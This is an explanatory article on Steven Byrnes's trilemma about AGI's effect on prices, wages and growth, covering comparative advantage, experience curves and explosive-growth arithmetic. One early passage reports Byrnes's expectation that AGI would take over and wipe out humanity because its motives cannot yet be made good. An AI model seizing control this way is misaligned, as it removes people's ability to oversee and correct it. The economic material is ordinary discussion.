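# Steven Byrnes's trilemma for applying traditional economics to AGI

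## The post and the economic ideas it uses

Steven Byrnes's trilemma is an argument about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the work of a capable adult without supervision, would affect prices, wages and economic growth. AGI would be both a worker and a factory product, and economists have long experience of what happens when an economy gains workers and when demand for a factory product rises. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that these two bodies of experience lead to opposite forecasts. His short post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes 2025) appeared on 13 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over advanced AI. It added a third widely accepted idea, that the world economy does not double every year, and concluded that nobody can consistently believe all three once AGI exists.

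Byrnes holds a physics PhD from Berkeley, worked as a physicist in universities and industry, and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, according to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* page. He is not an economist, and most of his work concerns the safety of a future AI that would learn the way a human brain does. Economics is a sideline, one of eight lines of work in his review of the year, *My AGI safety research* (2025). He explains there that many economists dismiss superintelligence, that he thinks they are wrong, and that "for some strange reason" he sometimes feels like arguing with them. Under the January post, he admitted to being rusty in the language of economics, and he reworded several passages after readers objected. That August, he expanded the post into a longer and ruder one.

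Byrnes illustrated the dispute he wanted to sort out with a four-day-old example, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025). The post, first published on the blog Maximum Progress, argued from two centuries of automation that people would still earn money from their work even if AGI could do every human task. LessWrong readers disliked it, and one who thought it deserved better noted that its score was −11. Another asked why anyone would pay a person $25 an hour for work that a machine did for $0.25. Byrnes saw two camps that weren't addressing each other's arguments, one sure that there is always new work and the other that machines always get cheaper.

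That description fits most of the exchange. Tabarrok wrote that the supply of machine intelligence would be neither infinite nor free, but did not say what it would cost. The reader with the $0.25 machine took the price as given. A third participant did give a reason, arguing that paying more produces more robots but cannot produce more people.

### What Byrnes means by AGI

Byrnes defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and teleoperated robots (robots that a person or machine controls remotely) that can do on its own what ambitious human adults do. He lists founding and running companies, research and development, learning new skills, working in teams, and handling a robot skilfully after a few hours of practice. The hardware is relevant because chips, electricity and robots have prices, and he asks what happens to those prices when AGI arrives.

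The AI systems of late 2026 fall short of that standard, though by less than a year earlier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, among the results that AI helped produce in ten days of November, and adds that human researchers still set the agenda. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

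What the agents can do unaided is changing fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's later estimates. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These numbers come from AI research inside one company and do not show whether the same systems could run a business or master an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) points out that the company did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Byrnes wrote at the end of 2025 that AGI by his definition did not yet exist, and guessed that the training methods behind current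 language models would level off before reaching it.

The post also rests on assumptions that Byrnes does not believe: free markets, the rule of law, and no AGI that takes over and wipes out humanity. He calls them "highly dubious" and says he mainly expects takeover. His reason, given elsewhere, is that people will be able to control such machines only while the machines are weak, that everything then depends on the machines' motives, and that nobody has yet invented a way to make those motives good. The trilemma is therefore a conditional argument about an economy in which people still own things and prices still move. One reader objected to this condition, arguing that AGI would amount to a new world political order rather than a supply of skilled labor. Byrnes answered that he had already said as much twice, and that people who want to discuss the economics should at least get the economics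 right.

### Prices, wages and trade

A demand curve shows how much of a good buyers want at each price, and a supply curve shows how much sellers will offer. The market price settles where the two curves cross. If a strawberry stall cuts its price from $4 to $3 and sells more boxes, its customers have moved along their demand curve, but the curve itself hasn't moved. If a heat wave makes people want more strawberries at every price, the whole curve shifts to the right. Something other than the price causes such a shift, and the shift usually changes the price.

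Supply curves shift too, and it takes time. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes imagined that demand for socks quadruples overnight. Socks cost more for some days, weeks or months while manufacturers build factories, hire, or retool. The price then returns to about its old level, because there is plenty of cotton. Economics teachers tend to describe this with two supply curves, a steep one for the short run and a flatter one for the long run, whereas Byrnes describes a single curve that moves right as the factories go up. Both descriptions give the same path for the price.

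Labor also has a demand curve, which comes from the marginal product, the extra output that one more worker brings. Suppose a café serves 30 drinks an hour with one barista, 50 with two and 60 with three, and each drink earns $2 after ingredients. The first barista adds $60 an hour, the second $40 and the third $20. The owner hires two baristas at a wage of $30 an hour and three at $20. In a competitive market, interchangeable workers all earn the same wage, so when three are employed, each earns $20, the marginal product of the last one hired. More baristas therefore means lower pay if nothing else changes. But if the owner opens a second counter, an extra barista adds more than before, the demand curve for baristas shifts to the right, and the wage can rise even though there are more of them.

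Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. If a person turns down a $200 shift to paint the kitchen, the job costs them $200 plus the price of the paint. Comparative advantage arises when two people with different opportunity costs can trade. For example, two housemates, Ana and Ben, each have six hours to cook dinners and repair bicycles. Ana needs half an hour for either task. Ben needs an hour for a dinner and three hours for a bicycle, so he is worse at both. But Ana gives up one bicycle repair for each dinner she cooks, while Ben gives up only a third of one, so Ben has the comparative advantage in cooking. If both split their time evenly, they produce nine dinners and seven repaired bicycles. If Ben only cooks, and Ana cooks three dinners and spends the rest of her time on bicycles, they produce nine dinners and nine repaired bicycles.

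The main text of Byrnes's post never mentions comparative advantage, although the dispute around the post is largely about that idea. Tabarrok raised it when he argued that people would keep jobs beside AGI for the same reason that Ben keeps cooking, and commenters raised it under both posts. The closest the main text comes is a bracketed remark that less-skilled workers can find jobs today even though more-skilled workers exist.

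### The three principles

The horns of the trilemma are three generalizations from economic history. They are not labor, capital and product, as one might suppose from how often the first two words come up in the discussion. (They come up because Byrnes thinks most economists go wrong by filing AGI under capital, alongside hammers.)

Principle A is that there is no "lump of labor". The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every newcomer who gets a job takes it from somebody else. This is wrong because newcomers also create work. They need haircuts, schools and plumbers, and some of them open shops. Byrnes grants that wages may dip in the very short term when the population rises, because the demand curve for labor slopes down. In the longer term, people find new productive things to do, the curve moves right, and labor keeps its high value or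 even becomes more valuable. By contrast, he says, if a trillion hammers appeared in his town, the residents could only try to dispose of them, and the price would fall towards zero.

The evidence is mostly historical. The world had about a billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion now, and over that time pay in the industrialized countries has risen many times over. People have also crowded into cities, where wages are generally higher than in the countryside; Byrnes calls dense cities engines of growth. These trends don't isolate the effect of adding workers, since technology improved throughout and ambitious people tend to move to cities. A clearer test came in 1980, when a boatlift from Cuba enlarged Miami's workforce by about 7% in a few months. The economist David Card found in 1990 that it had almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers there.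 George Borjas later looked only at men who had not finished high school and found a steep fall in their pay, and economists still argue over who was right. The evidence for the principle is stronger for labor in general, over decades, than for any one group of workers.

Principle B concerns experience curves. When demand for a product goes up, its price may rise for a while, but manufacturers then expand, and Byrnes expects economies of scale and research eventually to bring the price per unit below where it started. An experience curve gives the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. If cost falls 20% per doubling, the cost after *n* doublings is the starting cost multiplied by 0.8 to the power *n*, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of the starting cost. The engineer Theodore Wright published the first well-known experience curve in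 1936, showing that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about a fifth with every doubling. Solar panel prices have followed a similar curve for decades, falling from around $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to well under $1 now.

One of Byrnes's readers reasonably complained that the principle's name is misleading. If demand for candy doubles, a company can build a second factory just like the first and hire the same number of workers for it, without learning anything. This copying is enough to bring the price back down to its old level. Experience or invention is needed only for the price to fall further, and past curves do not guarantee that it will for a new product. The principle also does not cover things that nobody can manufacture, such as land in central London.

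Principle C is that the world economy does not grow explosively. Byrnes expresses it as the reaction he expects from an economist who hears a forecast of sustained growth far above 100% a year: "What are you, nuts??" Past growth has been far slower. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 1% a year in the half-century after 1820, nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and about 3% a year in the three decades after that. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one growing by 100% a year doubles every year and is 1,024 times as large after ten years.

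The same estimates show that the growth rate can change, since it was far below 1% before 1800. Two centuries of modest growth make a sudden jump surprising but don't explain what would prevent one. The other two principles each come with a mechanism. People look for profitable uses for spare workers, and manufacturers look for profit in a product that sells above its cost. Byrnes gives up Principle C, for which he offers no mechanism.

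## Why the three principles conflict

Byrnes begins by asking what happens to the price of chips, electricity and teleoperated robots once AGI exists. If an economy always finds valuable work for new workers (Principle A), the price stays high, because there will be another company for AGI to found or another problem for it to research, and buyers will pay accordingly. If manufactured goods get cheaper as demand for them grows (Principle B), the price falls, because factories will produce more AGI at a lower cost per unit.

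Neither forecast is self-evident. When a reader assumed that AI would be cheap, Byrnes replied with a story in which a witch's spell destroys almost every chip in the world and lets people make only one new chip a day. Buyers would then bid the price of computing up to the most that anyone could earn with it, and AI would be expensive however good its algorithms were. So the forecast of cheap AGI depends on how fast manufacturers can expand, and the forecast of expensive AGI depends on how fast new uses for it appear. In a footnote to *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that a superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run.

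### The race between supply and demand

In Byrnes's sock example, the process ends once the factories have caught up with demand, because extra socks don't make anyone want more socks. Demand for hammers is also limited, and Byrnes says he would switch off a hammer machine after the first trillion hammers even if it cost nothing to run. AGI, as he defines it, can find new business, so extra units add to the demand for units. The supply curve moves right as factories expand, the demand curve moves right as AGIs find more to do, and each movement makes the other more profitable.

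The price of AGI depends on whether the supply curve or the demand curve is moving faster. When the price is high, manufacturers can make a huge profit by building more AGI, and when it is low, entrepreneurs (human or AGI) can make a huge profit by putting cheap AGI to new uses. If either curve stopped moving, the other would catch up and the price would settle, but Byrnes sees nothing to stop them "until the surface of Earth is plastered with solar cells and factories". Such an economy would grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts Principle C.

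In his August 2025 follow-up, Byrnes made the stronger claim that the market for AGI has no equilibrium. He asked readers to imagine a factory that uses sunlight and common materials to build a copy of itself, then the two factories build two more, and so on. He added that biology already has such factories, since a cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight, can double in a day. His other precedent was humanity, which grew from a few thousand early humans to eight billion people with an economy of $80 trillion.

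The human case supports the idea that workers create demand for more workers, but the growth took many thousands of years, and the world's population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. The microbes show that physics allows fast copying, but cyanobacteria soon run out of nutrients and stop multiplying, and most of the open ocean stays nearly empty. Neither precedent gives a growth rate for machines, which Byrnes says nobody knows.

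### The argument in numbers

An invented example makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose each unit of AGI does work worth *v* dollars a year after running costs, each costs *c* dollars to build, and a fraction *d* of them wears out every year. If the owners spend all their income on new units, every existing unit pays for *v/c* new ones, and the number of units grows each year by

growth = *v/c* − *d*

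As long as *v* stays constant, the owners' income grows at the same rate, and so does the economy once AGI does nearly all the work. The table uses an assumed wear-out rate of 5% of units per year.

| Yearly value of one unit's work (*v*) | Cost of one unit (*c*) | Growth in units | Principle that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500,000 | 5% | B |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | 195% | C |
| $2,500 | $25,000 | 5% | A |
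| $2,500 | $1,250 | 195% | A and C |

In the first row, manufacturers never learn to build AGI cheaply. In the second they do, its work keeps its value, and growth is explosive. Growth returns to 5% in the third row only because the work has lost 95% of its value, a loss that Principle A rules out even when workers are plentiful. Growth exceeds 100% whenever a unit earns back its cost in less than about eleven months, so anyone who expects ordinary growth has to explain why the payback time stays longer than that. Even if the owners in the second row spent half their income on consumption, growth would still be 95%. To hold it at 5%, they would have to reinvest only a twentieth of their income.

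The fourth row complicates Byrnes's trilemma. Giving up Principle A does not by itself prevent an explosion, because cost can fall as fast as value. The principles also describe the direction of change but not its size, so all three can hold without an explosion. For example, if the cost falls from $500,000 to $400,000 while *v* stays at $50,000, growth is only 7.5%.

The three principles conflict only if the cost of AGI falls a lot or keeps falling. Suppose the cost starts at $500,000 and drops by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production. Growth in the example then passes 100% a year after about eleven doublings. These would take roughly forty to fifty years, since an economy growing by 5% a year needs fourteen years for the first doubling alone. If AGI instead cost $100,000 at the start, growth would be 45% in the first year. Byrnes's conclusion that explosive growth is inevitable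 therefore depends either on AGI being cheap early on, as he believes, or on waiting long enough for the cost to fall.

### High and low compared with what?

Several readers objected to the step about prices. One asked what units Byrnes was measuring prices in. This reader took Principle A to be about a chip's price as a share of the value someone can produce with it, and Principle B to be about its price as a share of the whole economy. On that reading, both can hold if the economy is growing, since a chip that earns $50,000 every year is a shrinking part of an economy that keeps doubling. The reader doubted that any general principle could predict the price in dollars, tons of rice or houses in Berkeley. Another reader also argued that both principles can hold if growth is very fast, and Byrnes replied that he basically agreed. But he told a third reader that the price of the whole package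 could not be both sustainably high and sustainably low.

Principle A is about AGI's rental price, which is what a year of one unit's work sells for, while Principle B is about its purchase price, which is what a buyer pays for the unit itself. A unit that costs $25,000 and does $50,000 of work a year satisfies both principles, so they do not contradict each other. But together they imply a high return, 200% a year in this example, which conflicts with Principle C.

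The purchase price could stay far above the cost of production for a while. Investors who want a 5% annual return after depreciation would pay up to $500,000 for a unit that earns $50,000 a year, even if it cost only $25,000 to build. Until factories could meet demand, the manufacturer would keep the difference. That affects who gets rich, but the manufacturer still has the same reason to build more factories.

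Another reader thought that time would solve the problem, because two-year-old AI will be cheap and the newest AI will be expensive. Most electronics follow this pattern, but it doesn't tell us what the older AI's work will be worth. If the older AI can still run a company and now rents for next to nothing, Principle A has failed for that kind of work. If it rents for as much as before but costs less to build, the payback time has shortened. The original question therefore remains when AGI is counted by the work it does rather than by model number.

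The claim that the market has no equilibrium drew a more technical objection. At any instant, sellers can raise the price until buyers want no more than is for sale, so the market can clear every day while supply and demand both grow. Economists have long studied such moving equilibria. The objection is correct, and the second row of the table describes a moving equilibrium. Byrnes can still defend the claim that the market has no resting point, where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth and expansion would stop, although even that point must exist somewhere, if only where the sunlight runs out. He had explained in January that he used "equilibration" for any process that settles down, which is looser than an economist's usage.

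### Could machines multiply that fast?

For growth far above 100% a year, the post refers readers to a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, instead of doing its own calculation. Shulman, an independent researcher, compares what machines cost with what they could earn. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, then cost about $30,000 and by his estimate did about as much calculation as a human brain, though it had less memory. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. With software good enough to do their jobs, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running day and night. The formula above then gives growth of about 2,900% a year.

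Shulman expects the true figure to be much lower, because chip factories are expensive and companies normally spread their cost over many years. TSMC, the largest manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. A company that wanted to double its output within a year would have to charge far more per chip, which Shulman thinks buyers could afford. He applies the same reasoning to industrial robots, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 and could each replace several workers if they had a skilled controller. Solar panels in the best locations take about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them, though building new panel factories lengthens that. With further technical progress, he thinks the economy could double every few months.

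The weak point is the $100 an hour, which such workers earn while they are scarce. Shulman does not expect it to last. He told 80,000 Hours that a lawyer's time would become cheaper relative to a piece of toast by a factor of tens of thousands or more, because thinking machines would multiply faster than energy and food. This is close to the fourth row of the table. His explosion only needs AGI's work to stay worth more than the machine, whereas Principle A in Byrnes's version needs the price of that work to stay high. The speed of Shulman's explosion then depends on energy and equipment, which expand more slowly than software.

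Energy also limits how long this growth can last. Humanity uses around 10¹³ watts, by Shulman's figures, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. If energy use grew in proportion to the economy, eleven doublings would take it to a tenth of that sunlight. At one doubling a year, growth would end in eleven years unless industry moved into space, as both Shulman and Byrnes think it could.

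Readers of the August post raised more immediate limits. One named electricity, chips and the materials for them, and argued that the slowest input would set the pace. Byrnes answered that AGI needs nothing rare, since nature builds brains from sugar, water and oxygen, and that people or AGIs would redesign any product to avoid a part in short supply. There is also plenty of open land for solar panels. The reader replied that a redesign involves many steps that must happen in sequence. This point holds as an argument about timing, because the existence of brains shows that a cheap thinking device is possible but not how to build one or how long that will take. The same reader suggested that growing organizations become bloated and inefficient. Byrnes replied, more convincingly, that other firms can enter the market if one gets too big.

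Shulman had looked for slow steps. Crystals take days to grow, metal takes time to cool, and pregnancy limits natural human population growth to about 4% a year. He accepted that an unavoidable delay in building factories would limit growth, but he had not found a good candidate. He said that companies making complex products have expanded by 30% to 50% a year for many years, and that chipmakers hold back partly because they fear a drop in demand and partly because skilled staff are hard to find. AGI would remove the shortage of skills but not every political obstacle, and Shulman thought that the great powers might agree to go more slowly.

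Economists tend to look for the bottleneck in work that machines cannot do. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their result, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still depend on slowly improving human labor hold back growth. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth can become ten times faster only with full automation, when its rate follows the growth of computing power and robots. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that self-reproducing machines would raise growth dramatically. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether AGI will leave anything for people to do. Byrnes's definition assumes that it won't, so a critic who relies on human bottlenecks is disputing that assumption rather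 than his reasoning from it.

### Who would buy it all?

One reader cited Say's law, the idea that people can buy things only because they have produced something to sell. The reader argued that extra demand for AGI would therefore have to come from extra production elsewhere, and asked where the resources would come from. Byrnes pointed to ordinary population growth, in which more people both demand and produce more of nearly everything, and said that AGIs would do the same.

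Another reader objected that people consume things for their own sake, and that it was unclear how an AI would. Byrnes proposed imagining AGIs that want films and cars, which would make them like any other growing population. He then replaced films and cars with ambitious projects such as curing cancer. He said that Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on rockets, and that an economy can run on such spending as well as on films. The reader was not persuaded, and replied that if all listed companies announced they were putting all their funds into rockets with no thought of profit, their shareholders and lenders would panic.

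Say's law supports Byrnes's argument, because the sale of AGI's work creates income that somebody can spend. The reader's remaining point is about who that somebody is. Owners will keep buying machines only if they expect to sell something to an eventual customer or want the machines' output for themselves. While factories are building more factories, the question of who wants the final output can wait for several doublings, and people with a hundred times today's income would probably think of something to want. But the formula assumes that owners will want to reinvest everything, which the technology does not guarantee.

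### Growth that GDP might miss

In August Byrnes complicated his own trilemma by writing that the world could change beyond recognition every month without high growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output. A new technology would barely show up in GDP, for example, if it were very cheap while regulation kept other things expensive.

The reason is that statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose AGI-made goods account for 5% of spending and their quantity grows by 200% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is about 12%. If the AGI-made goods become so cheap that they account for only 1% of spending, total growth is about 4%, even though their quantity still triples every year.

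The economist Philip Trammell has shown that better data would not fully solve the problem. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines an economy whose only product is food, growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, but measured growth falls towards 1% as they spend a larger share of their money on music. He thinks that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse. One of Byrnes's readers disagreed, arguing that real GDP would reflect a technology that transformed many industries. Trammell nevertheless told the research group Epoch AI in an interview that growth about ten times faster than today's, or around 30% a year, was more likely than not within fifty years. That is still far below Byrnes's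 threshold.

If Principle C is a claim about GDP, it might be compatible with the other two, which would resolve the trilemma in a way Byrnes did not list in January. He could restate the principle in terms of physical quantities such as factories, robots and energy. The three principles would then conflict again, because the formula counts units regardless of how statisticians value them. But the restated principle would need its own evidence, since the usual history of economic growth is a history of GDP. Energy use, which has risen by about 2% a year over the past half-century, would provide that evidence.

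### Chip prices and growth in 2025 and 2026

Chips are the one part of Byrnes's package that already has a busy rental market. An H100 typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, down from $4 or more when the chips were scarcest in 2023. Amazon's cloud business cut its hourly price for H100 machines by about 44% in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving machines with the newer H200 by about 15% in January 2026. We would expect a fall and then a rise if supply got ahead of demand and demand then caught up, but Amazon is only one seller and the two price changes were for different products.

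Purchase prices of the best chips have not fallen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a next-generation Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, at least as much as an H100. It does more than twice as many calculations per second, so the cost per calculation fell. Whether chips became cheaper depends on whether one measures the price per chip or per calculation, the same ambiguity that Byrnes's reader had complained about.

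At $2.50 an hour, an H100 rented out nonstop would bring in about $22,000 a year, against a price of roughly $30,000. Those numbers shouldn't go into the formula, because they leave out electricity, buildings, networking and staff, and because a chip loses value much faster than 5% a year when better ones keep arriving. More importantly, the rent reflects what a chip is worth to people using current AI, which still needs them. It is a poor guide to what the chip would earn running an AI that could run a business alone.

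World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and in January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast about the same growth for 2026. This is consistent with what Shulman's account predicts at this stage. Historically, he says, doubling computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do only some of the tasks in the economy. He expects each doubling of computing to bring a full doubling of revenue or more as AI learns to replace people, so this ratio is a more useful warning sign than GDP.

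The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed other signs, including a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Trammell updated Nordhaus's figures and told Epoch AI that they were as flat as before, but added that such indicators can lag badly. Small effects are also hard to see. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, and growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

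## Whether comparative advantage protects human wages

Byrnes's January post describes how an economy that doubles every few months could pay human workers well or badly. If AGI stays expensive, people keep a well-paid niche, but if it becomes cheap, they can't earn enough to eat. He didn't choose between these in the post, but he told a reader in the comments that he expects the low-wage outcome. Most of those who expect high wages rely on comparative advantage, the principle that Ben should cook even though Ana cooks faster, if Ana's time is better spent on other work.

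### Two centuries of automation

Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* begins with the claim that the labor share, the fraction of total income that people receive for their work, has stayed at 50 to 60% for at least 200 years, even as machines took over nearly everything that workers did in 1800. He blames the apparent decline since the 1990s on a shift from wages to health insurance and pensions, but official American figures include those benefits and still show some decline. He argues that automation makes goods cheaper, and people spend the savings on other things that take work to produce. Mechanized farming left families with money for clothes and cars. The printing press eliminated the most laborious part of making a book, but demand for books grew so much that more people became authors. Much of the gain goes to workers because companies can add machines more easily than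 anyone can add people.

These mechanisms operated while machines still needed people for something. Once AGI can sew the clothes, build the cars and write the books, the extra spending need not go to human workers. Horses also benefited from the first steam engines, as one of Tabarrok's readers pointed out, because railways made their work more productive. They did badly only when engines took over the rest of that work. The labor share is also a poor guide to pay. If output grew a thousandfold while the share fell from 60% to 0.1%, workers as a group would earn two-thirds more.

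Tabarrok's other evidence is that low-skilled workers' incomes rose over three centuries, even as population growth, cities and better transport put the average worker in competition with many millions of others, some of them better at every task. He credited comparative advantage for the rise but withdrew that explanation four weeks later. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) attributes most of the rise to technology and capital, which grew faster than the number of workers.

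The comparison is also weak because nobody can manufacture gifted people. A reader of the follow-up estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. The AI estimate applies only if a spare chip is available, but factories can make more chips.

### Why horses lost their jobs

The follow-up takes its title from the most common reply to the first post, which was that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something and engines replaced them anyway. Tabarrok was also answering Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), which modeled AI workers as perfect substitutes for human ones. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same rate in every task, so an AI that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok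 thinks this is unlikely, since employers don't treat even graduates and non-graduates as perfect substitutes. An AI might match 1,000 programmers but only two economists, and more AI would then make each human economist more useful. He argues that engines, by contrast, were about 100 times better than horses at everything.

If the AI rents for $100 an hour, a client could pay a human economist up to $50 an hour and a human programmer up to ten cents. People would choose to work as economists and could live reasonably well. If the AI rents for $1 an hour, the economists get at most 50 cents. Comparative advantage determines which job people do, but whether they can live on the pay depends on the AI's rental price. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

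Tabarrok himself warns that wages may fall even as people produce more, because AI could make their products so plentiful that prices drop faster than productivity rises. His claim about engines is also doubtful. Readers objected that horses can reproduce, find their own food and heal their own injuries, which no engine can do. So horses and engines were imperfect substitutes, but horses still lost most of their jobs, and Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

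He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer can earn a living even when food is cheap because a tractor lets one person grow so much of it. But AGI in Byrnes's sense can also drive the tractor, so a human farmer would have to outbid the AGI for it.

### Smith's scarce computing

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on people being especially good at anything. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a job because the capitalist's time is limited. Smith calls this kind of limit a producer-specific constraint, and he thinks the constraint for AI is computing power, which people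 don't need in order to work.

In his example, an AI using one gigaflop of computing (a stand-in for whatever an appointment really requires) provides $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor provides $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for medicine therefore yields $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI would provide five times as much value.

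The human's fee depends on the price of the gigaflop, *p*. The patient gains 1,000 − *p* from seeing the AI and 200 − fee from seeing the human, so they prefer the human only if the fee is below *p* − 800. The middle column of the table assumes the patient must buy a whole AI appointment or none. The last column assumes the patient can see the human and buy the other four-fifths of the value from the AI, in which case the human can charge up to *p*/5. The fee can't exceed $200 in either case, because the human's work is worth only that much.

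| Price of a gigaflop (*p*) | Highest human fee, whole AI appointments only | Highest human fee, partial AI appointments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $180 |
| $800 | $0 | $160 |
| $100 | $0 | $20 |
| $1 | $0 | $0.20 |

The human doctor does well in the first row but has lost the job, or most of the income, by the fourth, even though comparative advantage applies in every row. The price *p* stays at $2,000 as long as there is too little computing to do all the engineering worth that much. Once factories have built enough computing for all that work, its owners put the extra computing to less valuable uses and *p* falls.

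One of Smith's readers expected that, because microchips and solar panels had become far cheaper as demand for them rose. Smith answered that no amount of computing could make his argument irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of AI's best uses rises "without limit". This is the exchange Byrnes described ten months later. The reader relied on Principle B and Smith on Principle A, and neither tried to show which effect would be faster. Growing demand does not always keep a price up. People today are far richer than in 1800 and use vastly more artificial light, but its price has fallen more than a thousandfold.

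Smith gave one reason to expect the supply of computing to grow slowly. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so he reasoned that something other than energy must be making computing hard to produce. The blogger Steve Newman, who published their March 2024 emails as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, replied that the world could still build more factories or keep building the previous generation, and Smith agreed. Chips have also become much cheaper per calculation even as their factories have become more expensive, so Rock's law is weak evidence for lasting scarcity.

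Newman then asked why a ruler who cared only about output would feed people instead of spending the same resources on chip factories. Smith didn't dispute the logic and compared the scenario to the textbook economy in which one person owns everything and the rest starve. The two agreed that people will have plenty of work if natural or government limits restrict how much AI anyone can build, and that people can live without work if governments share out the wealth. They agreed that otherwise many will become destitute, though Smith added that this also requires AI to replace every human skill.

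Smith put that condition at the top of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* when he reissued the post in 2026. The new version says that human jobs are safe if some constraint applies to AI and not to people, and that readers can take the post as an argument for restricting data centers, though perhaps not with the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. A restriction could work by limiting the supply of AI and so keeping its rental price high, which means suspending Principle B by law. It would also slow the growth that Smith is counting on to make customers rich enough to pay $2,000 for a human doctor.

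### The argument in 2026

Other writers have continued the dispute without settling the question of price. In May 2026, Econlib ran an essay comparing people to an apprentice who winds bobbins so that a master weaver can stay at the loom. It concedes that very cheap computing would lower wages, but argues that computing may not get much cheaper. The cost of running an AI as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, fell 280-fold in about two years, but shrinking transistors to the width of an atom would increase density only another 140-fold. This limit is weak because much of the 280-fold saving came from better software and smaller models, and a limit on transistor size doesn't limit how many chips people make.

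In his 19 November post *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) calls fears of total job loss a misunderstanding of price theory. In his example, Betty is better than Adam at growing both carrots and bananas, but Adam gives up fewer bananas for each carrot than she does, so he should grow the carrots. That reasoning is correct for one Adam and one Betty, but if the field's owner can get a second Betty for less than it costs to feed Adam, the example gives no reason to keep him.

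On the other side, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay. It cites a study of millions of payroll records, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after late 2022, while experienced colleagues kept their jobs. The essay calls this evidence inconclusive. The evidence comes from AI that still needs experienced people, so it is weak evidence about the effects of AI that doesn't.

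A reader of that essay claimed that AI's opportunity cost falls to zero once people can copy it endlessly, because they can double the number of AIs instead of choosing between two jobs. This is slightly overstated, since the cost falls only to that of another copy and the hardware to run it, which would be small if Byrnes is right. Another reader, more usefully, pointed out that AI would also make goods cheaper, so what matters is whether wages fall faster than the price of the things people need. Shulman's forecast about lawyers and toast is discouraging, since he expects the price of thinking to fall much faster than the price of food.

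### Cheap to build or cheap to hire

Byrnes guesses that superhuman AGI would cost under $0.10 an hour to run at current prices, and he expects that figure to fall with experience. If employers could rent as much AGI as they wanted at that price, a person who did the same work just as well would earn at most $1 for a ten-hour day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

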